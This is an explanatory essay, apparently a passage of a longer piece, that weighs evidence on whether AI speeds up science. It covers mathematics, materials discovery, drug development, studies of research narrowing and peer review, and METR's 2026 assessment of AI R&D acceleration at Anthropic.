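The number of problems that mathematicians and AI solve each year is an imperfect measure of the speed of mathematics, because it depends on which problems someone includes and gives a minor question as much weight as a famous one. OpenAI's 9% is also hard to interpret, since a different list of 4,000 problems could give a very different rate.

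A proof can also settle a question without explaining much. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check proofs. An attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why, and many of them wanted a proof mainly to find that out.

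### New materials

In materials science, no single measure of progress had clearly stalled, but chemists were finding new crystals slowly, and a new material often takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into a product. AI has greatly increased the number of candidate materials, but the number of useful ones has hardly changed.

In 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, which predicts whether a crystal would be stable. Stable means that the atoms can't reach a lower energy by separating into other known materials. GNoME worked in a loop:

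1. Generate candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals.
2. Use a neural network to estimate each candidate's energy and keep the promising ones.
3. Check those with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics.
4. Train the network on the results and start again.

The share of GNoME's candidate crystals that passed the stability check rose from under 10% to over 80%. Researchers had known of about 48,000 stable crystals, and GNoME predicted about 381,000 more. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are realistic.

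The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful at the same time. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that made them impractical for products. GNoME had also predicted only whether a material would be stable, not whether it would work well in a battery or magnet.

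Another problem is that GNoME's calculations assume perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. In real crystals, two similar elements often occupy the same positions at random. A program may then list several ordered arrangements as new materials, when a chemist who tried to make them would get one disordered material that is already known.

This problem also affected an early attempt to make predicted materials automatically. In 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, spent 17 days trying to make 58 materials, chosen with the help of GNoME's data, and reported 41 successes. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. About two-thirds of its successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The laboratory's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, replied that the aim had been to show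 what an autonomous laboratory could do. A-Lab did show that robots can carry out syntheses quickly, but that speed is of limited use if the laboratory misidentifies its products.

Synthesis is also still slow. At A-Lab's pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, trying to make each of GNoME's 381,000 materials once would take about 300 years, so chemists need a way to choose the few worth making.

Some researchers have instead looked for materials suited to a particular use. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32 million candidates for a battery electrolyte, the material that carries charge between a battery's two ends. They used AI and physics calculations to narrow these to 18 in about 80 hours. In 2024, the laboratory reported that it had made one of them and tested it in a working battery. The material replaced up to about 70% of the lithium with sodium, which is cheaper.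 The battery was a prototype, still far from a commercial product.

Microsoft's MatterGen goes further and generates materials with a requested property. In a test published in 2025, the researchers requested a compound with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and measured 169 in the one they made, which is reasonably close. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later pointed out that this compound was essentially one that researchers had first described in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data. The test is therefore better evidence that MatterGen can predict properties than that it can find new materials.

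#### The paper that MIT disavowed

For a few months, the best evidence that AI speeds up materials research seemed to be an economics paper that MIT has since disavowed. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted it in November 2024. He claimed that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to the research teams of 1,018 scientists in random order, which would have made the study an unusually strong test. He also claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

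Economists had lacked numbers like these, which traced the gain from the laboratory to the product. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

The paper's numbers aren't usable, even as a rough guide. AI may still help materials scientists, but without these numbers the field has no good measurement of how much.

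### New drugs

The long fall in new drugs per research dollar, known as Eroom's law, ended around 2010, before AI could have had much effect. Drug development still typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to Hill and Stein. AI companies have so far mostly shortened the early part, in which researchers choose a protein to target and design a molecule that acts on it.

The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. It started in 2019 and had a candidate ready for further laboratory and animal tests about 18 months later. In June 2025, it published the results of a trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among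 the 17 on a placebo.

This result is encouraging but very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo. The trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. About six years after the project began, the drug still needed larger trials.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further in testing. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before approval. Whether it counts as designed by AI depends on the definition, because its makers used software from Schrödinger that mainly simulates the physics of how molecules bind, with machine learning in a supporting role.

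Other projects have failed. The company Recursion used AI to compare images of cells and picked an existing compound, REC-994, to treat a disease of blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug in May 2025, when longer-term data didn't confirm the early signs of a benefit.

A few examples can't show whether AI improves a drug's odds of success in trials, so Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted all the trials they could find up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 (88%) succeeded, well above the usual 40% to 65%. Ten had completed phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, and four of those succeeded. That is close to the industry average, but with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

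AI may be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but not yet better at choosing what those molecules should do. This fits Scannell and Bosley's argument that the main problem in drug research is tests that poorly predict results in patients. Companies may also have chosen well-understood targets for their first AI-designed drugs, which would make success more likely however they designed the molecules.

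The design tools have kept improving. In February 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a system that predicts how proteins interact with possible drugs more accurately than AlphaFold 3. Scientific American reports that the results impressed researchers, but that the company is keeping the system private and explained little about how it works. Results that Anthropic released in October 2026 were also largely preclinical, meaning they came before any tests in people.

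Better design can shorten only part of a drug's development. Suppose a drug takes five years to reach its first human trial and seven more to finish its trials. If AI cuts the first five years to a year and a half, the total falls from 12 years to 8.5, which is about 1.4 times as fast. A candidate that entered trials in 2027 would still finish them in 2034. AI would save more time if it prevented failures.

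### Why the results differ so much

The table shows what AI could learn from in each of the four fields and what it takes to check its answers.

| Field | Data | Checking an answer | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | About 130,000 public structures, hundreds of millions of sequences | Free if the structure is already known, otherwise about $100,000 and months of work | Needed for training data, but not for every prediction |
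| Mathematics | A large written record, and AI can check new attempts for more | A computer can check a formal proof | None |
| Materials | About 48,000 stable crystals, far fewer records of failed syntheses | Calculating stability is cheap, but proving usefulness can take years | Needed for every material |
| Drugs | Many laboratory results, few results from patients, much of it private | Years of trials | Needed for every drug, eventually in people |

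The time and money needed to check each attempt seem to matter most. Roughly one drug in ten that enters human trials wins approval, close to the 9% success rate of OpenAI's model on its 4,000 problems. That rate produced hundreds of results in mathematics, where a failed attempt uses only some computing time. A similar rate in medicine has led to decades of complaints about slow progress, because each failure can take years and many millions of dollars.

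More data can partly make up for the expense of testing predictions. AlphaFold's predictions are useful because biologists had already run 130,000 experiments, and the system learned enough from them to make correct predictions about proteins that nobody had tested. It also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps biologists identify the predictions that need an experiment. Materials scientists could get closer to this if they published their failed syntheses, which they rarely do. Drug researchers would find it harder, since even a complete public record of past trials would cover only a few thousand drugs, and many of those failed for unclear reasons.

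Physical tests limit the gain from AI even when it predicts well. This is the bottleneck in Jones's model, in which most of the time soon goes to work that AI can't speed up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and also found that physical experiments and validation increasingly hold up research as AI speeds up computational work.

These four fields aren't a fair sample of those that have stalled. They are well known partly because AI companies chose them, and a company looking for an impressive result will prefer a problem with good data and a clear score. Protein structure and mathematics are therefore poor guides to how much AI would help with coal-fired power stations or airliner speed. Materials and drugs are probably better guides to a typical stalled field, where someone has to build the thing to find out whether it works.

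## Why faster research tasks may not mean faster science

Many scientists now save hours every week by using AI, but that doesn't mean their fields advance faster. Extra ideas and papers don't help if nobody has time to test the ideas or read the papers. So far, studies of science as a whole have measured hours, papers and citations much better than they have measured discoveries.

### Hours saved and ideas untested

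The broadest study of AI use in science (Codreanu et al., September 2026) comes from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on research.

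Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would let a scientist do about 18% more work. But *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports, citing a lead author of the study, that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. If checking takes exactly a quarter, 5.25 hours remain and the gain falls to about 13%. Even if every part of a project sped up by 13%, a 20-year wait for the next improvement would still last almost 18 years.

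The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. Hall adds that the 637 respondents came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. Two of the three organisations behind the study build or sell AI, so they benefit from a high estimate, though they did publish the less flattering results about checking.

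About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

A growing backlog of hypotheses can be useful, but only to the extent that scientists can choose well among them. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year, and one in ten is correct. It makes two discoveries a year. If AI raises the supply of equally good hypotheses to 30 a year, the backlog grows by ten a year, and the laboratory still makes two discoveries if it chooses among them at random. If its scientists could always tell which 20 were the most promising, they would make three. Mihai Codreanu acknowledged to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects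 that many are worth considering.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) found that Gemini users did more data analysis and modelling, which accounted for 42% of interactions. Doing these tasks faster does not shorten the time cells take to grow. In the OpenAI study's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They mostly gave faster research tasks as the reason, but faster tasks may not lead to faster discovery.

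About half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, but most also reported broader research agendas and greater ambition. A scientist might well use AI to read more widely and still pick the project that AI makes easiest. Safer projects would be a particular problem in a stalled field, because the existing method has few improvements left and developing a replacement is usually riskier.

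### Whether AI narrows research

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

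Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

To compare the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers about similar things lie close together. They then took batches of papers and measured how far each batch spread:

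Knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖p − c‖ in the batch

Here p is the position of a paper, c is the average position of the batch, and the bars mean the distance between the two. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers had a smaller extent in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the subfields, of which there were over 200.

The 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers. It doesn't show that scientists as a whole now study fewer topics, although some descriptions of the result, including the study's own abstract, make it sound as if AI had narrowed the range of topics scientists study by that amount. Papers that make up 0.75% of the total could hardly have had such a large effect.

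The study's other well-known figure, a 22% fall in scientists' engagement with one another, also comes from comparing papers. Hao and colleagues checked how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. These papers cited each other 22% less often when the earlier work had used AI. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds" that gather around a popular topic without building on each other's research.

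A less worrying explanation is that researchers in unrelated fields use the same AI methods. A geologist and a cancer researcher who both borrow an image-recognition method have little reason to cite each other. An AI paper and the papers that cite it together cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than a non-AI paper and its citing papers.

#### What the comparison can show about cause

None of these differences establishes that AI was the cause, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may publish more and also adopt new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage when they compared scientists who had started their careers in similar positions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They write that they "cannot fully identify" the causal link.

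The estimates have also changed a lot between versions of the study. In a 2024 version, cited in Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), scientists who used AI published 67% more papers, rather than three times as many, and became team leaders four years earlier, rather than 1.37 years.

The supply of data is a plausible cause of the narrowing. AI needs a lot of data, so scientists use it mostly on topics where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues found that AI use correlated much more closely with data availability than with funding. But the same pattern could appear even if no scientist changed topic because of AI, since those who already worked with large data sets would be the first to use it.

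A better test would compare the same field before and after a new tool arrives. The arrival of AlphaFold comes close to such a test, and Hill and Stein found that basic research then moved towards less-studied proteins. This evidence comes from only one tool and may not apply to all of science, but it shows that AI doesn't always narrow research.

Much of the AI in the *Nature* study also predates today's chatbots. The most common methods include principal component analysis and support vector machines, statistical techniques that are decades older. The researchers found the same patterns in the few years of data on generative AI, but call that analysis preliminary.

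### How one breakthrough could delay the next

Researchers can also crowd together because one approach works extremely well. Lu, Bao and colleagues studied this in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 (*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, 2026). James Evans of the University of Chicago co-wrote this study, the one in *Nature*, and the earlier work with Johan Chu on large fields, so the three are not fully independent.

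Lu and colleagues took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly researchers' attention was divided among them. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a few account for almost all uses. It was flat for more than 25 years, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same eight years.

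The researchers also tracked 918,862 moves between AI, computer systems and theory, and found that 54% ended in AI. That share may reflect only a modest net shift, because up to half of all moves could have ended in AI even if as many people had left the field as joined it. It implies that at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out of it over 36 years.

The paper's main claim is about the number of active ideas. A noun counts as an active idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as a dead one after three years below that level. The number of active ideas followed an S-curve after each breakthrough, and each new curve had a higher ceiling than the last. But the number later fell below the ceiling. The drop was slight after AlexNet, a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and much steeper after the Transformer. The pattern was similar in structural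 biology after AlphaFold and after cryo-electron microscopy, a technique for imaging frozen molecules.

#### From narrow attention to a longer plateau

If researchers abandon other approaches while the current one is improving, the next method may not be ready when the current one stops improving. Suppose the next method needs 200 researcher-years of work, and the current one will stop improving in ten years. If 20 people work on the next method, they finish it by then and the field has no plateau. If only five do, they will have completed 50 researcher-years of work, and the remaining 150 would take them another 30 years.

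In practice, people would leave the stalled method for the neglected one. The plateau would last less than a year and a half if 100 of them could start at once, but seven and a half years if only 15 had the right skills. Concentrating research on one method therefore does the most damage when skills are hard to replace or when nobody remains to teach the neglected approach. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, attracted few researchers for decades, and their later success depended on those who kept working on them.

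The study doesn't show that such a delay has happened. The newsletter article *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a noun isn't the same as an idea, since researchers can describe a new method in familiar words. It also notes that computing power and investment grew at the same time as interest in the Transformer, so the data can't isolate the effect of that interest. A shortfall below a fitted ceiling is also weak evidence, because estimates of such ceilings are so unreliable. Lu and colleagues themselves say that the period since large language models took off is too short for a firm conclusion.

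Other approaches can also lose share without losing researchers. The share of computer-science papers outside AI fell from 60% to about 45%, but if the total number of papers grew by more than a third over those eight years, researchers were publishing more work outside AI than before. The evidence that attention has narrowed is fairly good, but the claim that this delays breakthroughs still rests mostly on argument.

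### More papers and the people who have to read them

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the broadest case that AI could slow science down. They point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, or about 5.6% a year, while progress stayed constant or slowed on every measure they know of. They compare using AI to write papers faster to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

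In their submission to the senators, Kapoor and Narayanan say AI might make things worse by letting scientists use methods they don't fully understand. The resulting errors can mislead others for years. They collected flaws in over 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. In a typical case, the researchers had tested a model on data used to train it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool.

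They also worry that good predictions could make scientists stop looking for explanations. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the positions of the planets with models that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. If they had been satisfied with that accuracy, they would have had little reason to look for a better theory.

The claim that more papers need not bring more progress is well supported. Research productivity has fallen in most fields that economists have measured. Kapoor and Narayanan also rely on the disruption index, which is disputed. But extra papers produced with AI would slow science only if they misled people or took up time that reviewers would have spent on better work.

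Theoretical computer science shows how quickly the second problem can grow. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2027 committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or many more without new rules. The committee introduced the rules, but STOC's public list still shows 1,665 papers. That is about 17 papers for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with about eight if there had been 800 papers. Both figures assume one reader per paper, and a paper usually needs several.

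Submissions also rose at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

The committee says AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problems or their fields. For 2027, STOC limits authors to five submissions, publishes every submission with its authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining the result. These rules are a reasonable response to authors who can't explain their own papers, but they don't make proofs faster to check.

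AI has recently solved problems that theorists had worked on for decades, so more submissions don't prove worse science. Some of the extra papers are probably very good, but reviewers have to read the rest to find them.

Some conferences ask authors who submit more papers to review more. This divides the work fairly, but Lu and colleagues argue that it could narrow a field further. In their simulation of 100 scientists, the five most prolific came to dominate reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. This result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers favour work that resembles their own, so it shows only that the problem is possible.

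### Whether AI can do the checking too

AI may be able to help review papers as well as write them. The theorist Uriel Feige thinks that AI can improve both the speed and the quality of conference reviewing (*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, 2026). The STOC conference already lets its reviewers use language models to check proofs and earlier work, as long as the reviewers make the final judgement.

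AI is already fairly good at finding mistakes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions are harder to notice because the reviewer has to know what should have been there. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the test can't show how much time the tools would save.

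Google has tried its Paper Assistant Tool on real submissions. Before the 2026 STOC deadline, authors could ask for private feedback that the committee never saw (Woodruff, *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*). One in ten of the 124 authors who answered a survey said the tool had found a significant error in their theoretical results that took over an hour to fix. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that more than a third of 733 respondents said the same at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

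These numbers are impressive because reviewers rarely check every proof in full and might have missed many of these errors. But only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors said that the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. An author can quickly dismiss a mistaken comment about their own proof, but a reviewer who knows the paper less well may need much longer, so a tool that saves authors time could slow reviewers down.

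Reviewers also have to judge whether a result matters, and AI seems less reliable at this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One complained that an AI reviewer "misses the main point of the paper." That comment comes from a list of failures, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. When a conference has twice as many correct papers as it can accept, judging which results matter is the most important part of reviewing.

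#### Automated laboratories

Better reviewing would not reduce the backlog of untested hypotheses. To reduce it, some scientists are building automated laboratories, in which software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The laboratory in the earlier example would need only 50% more testing capacity to test all 30 of its hypotheses each year.

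Robots can supply that in some kinds of chemistry, but not yet in most of science. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that physical laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Robotic laboratories can also be too expensive for many research groups. The dispute over whether A-Lab had made any new materials shows that speed alone isn't enough.

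In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) reaches a similar view of biology and medicine. Laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but examples of AI repeatedly revising its hypotheses in response to experiments are still often anecdotal. Biological tests are slow and each gives only part of the answer, so an AI system gets little feedback to learn from.

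## AI research as a test of the claim

Researchers who build AI get answers much faster than biologists do. They run most of their experiments on computers, often score the results automatically, and use AI themselves at almost every step. If AI speeds up research anywhere, it should do so here. AI research has also had a much-discussed plateau.

### One method slowed while the field sped up

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that larger runs were bringing smaller gains than the companies had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

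Researchers had had reason to expect this since 2020, when Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to computing power^(−0.05). Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much again.

Another method had already appeared by the time of the news reports. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. This training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers. Companies later used the same technique to train models to take actions, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors.

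The difference shows in the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests into a single score. Among models without this training, the best score rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 134.3 in October, but only to 135.8 by early February 2025. A single score can be off by several points, so the slowdown alone is weak evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, reached 154 in November 2025.

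Epoch AI found that the best score across all models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. o1-preview came out five months later, so either the April date is imprecise or something else also contributed to the speedup.

Progress from pretraining slowed while progress in AI as a whole sped up. Other fields have also kept advancing by moving to new methods, though reasoning training builds on pretrained models, whereas jet engines replaced piston engines. The AI case is poor evidence that AI can shorten a plateau, because people developed reasoning training when AI agents were still too weak to help much, and there was hardly any delay to shorten.

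### A forecast that multiplied two S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* predicted in February 2026 that the field itself might soon level off. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and calculates the horizon from this formula:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

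Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is 60 minutes, the model succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to a later update to the measure (METR, 2026).

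The three University of Pennsylvania researchers behind the forecast split the horizon into two parts:

Horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from pretraining and other training that doesn't involve reasoning. Base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Suppose base ability levels off at 10-minute tasks, and reasoning can eventually multiply this by 20. When reasoning is halfway up its S-curve, the multiplier is 10.5 and the horizon is 105 minutes. After that, the horizon can rise to at most 200 minutes.

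The formula can explain why progress looked exponential for so long. A single S-curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, but overall growth speeds up again when a second S-curve begins to multiply the first. Growth stops once the last S-curve levels off, unless researchers find something new to multiply by.

The formula, fitted to 15 leading models, put the midpoint of the base curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. A simpler fit with a single S-curve put the midpoint in June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for the single S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because squared errors in task length depend mostly on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of task length, which give a 10% error the same weight on a short task as on a long one.

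#### What later measurements showed

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. The newest model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of just under three hours. Because it came out after the curve's midpoint, the ceiling had to be less than about twice its horizon, or six hours. METR then revised its set of tasks, which raised the model's horizon to about four hours and the implied ceiling to about eight. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the forecast, reached about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16, according to Anthropic, and METR described it as near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

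The two-part formula has lasted longer because it predicts a later slowdown. After June 2026, both parts would be past their midpoints, so each could not quite double, and the horizon would grow less than fourfold. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated early in 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, the horizon would pass the fourfold limit in about seven months, around January 2027.

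METR may not be able to measure that directly. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest, and it is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Scores on other tests show no sign of a slowdown up to October.

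The Pennsylvania researchers wanted to show that the data did little to distinguish a plateau from continued exponential growth, and they did not claim that a plateau was certain. They were right that the older data allowed both, but their fitted ceilings were no more reliable than those forecasters have estimated for other technologies.

### Limits on larger training runs

A panel of 12 experts for Stanford University's AI100 project, which reviews the state of AI every five years, also thinks scaling is hitting limits. In *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) reports that the panel thinks companies are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning.

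Better algorithms could keep AI improving even if training runs stopped growing. But a shortage of computing power would probably slow progress, because researchers also need it to test new algorithms.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about AI and its risks had previously come from AI companies themselves.

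Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing, and its own forecasts. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. METR had to request each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

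#### What "twice as fast" means

METR defines acceleration as the new growth rate divided by the old one. An acceleration of 2 means that a company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. For exponential growth, METR divides the logarithms of the yearly growth factors. If a quantity used to triple every year and now grows ninefold, its acceleration is log 9 / log 3, or 2.

Without AI, Anthropic's pace today might differ from its old pace. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the assessment, gives METR's invented example of a quantity that used to double each year, now grows ninefold each year, and would triple without AI. Its exponential growth rate is about 3.2 times what it used to be, but only twice what it would be without AI. METR can observe the past and current rates, but it can only guess the rate without AI.

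METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, and by about 29 points a year after that.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
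| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Unreleased models account for part of the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 without the most recent ones.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration never happened. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do, so the comparison with rivals could understate its progress.

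The index also adds uncertainty, because how much ability a point represents depends on how the statistical model combines easy and hard tests. If each point gained since October 2025 represented two-thirds as much ability as an earlier one, the 29 points would equal about 19 earlier points, and the acceleration would be 1.3. METR also warns that models are approaching full marks on many of Anthropic's tests, and that the estimate for well-specified tasks may not apply to broader ones.

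#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first jump in late 2025. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

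The evidence for this share is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

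METR's independence has limits too. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A competing explanation is that reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than it reached OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about as much, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist asks why they should be credited with Anthropic's.

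This argument fits the public scores, including the smaller acceleration across all developers. METR's explanation could still be right about October 2026 if the gains from the new training were fading just as AI became more useful. But that would require the two effects to offset each other by coincidence, and the evidence that might confirm it is redacted.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a mixture of causes. The same data fit a one-time jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. With so few models, METR's graph can't rule this out.

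Anthropic's own estimates were also uncertain. Its August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold by July, though METR agreed that the models at the time posed little risk of catastrophe.

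### How much faster the researchers would have to work

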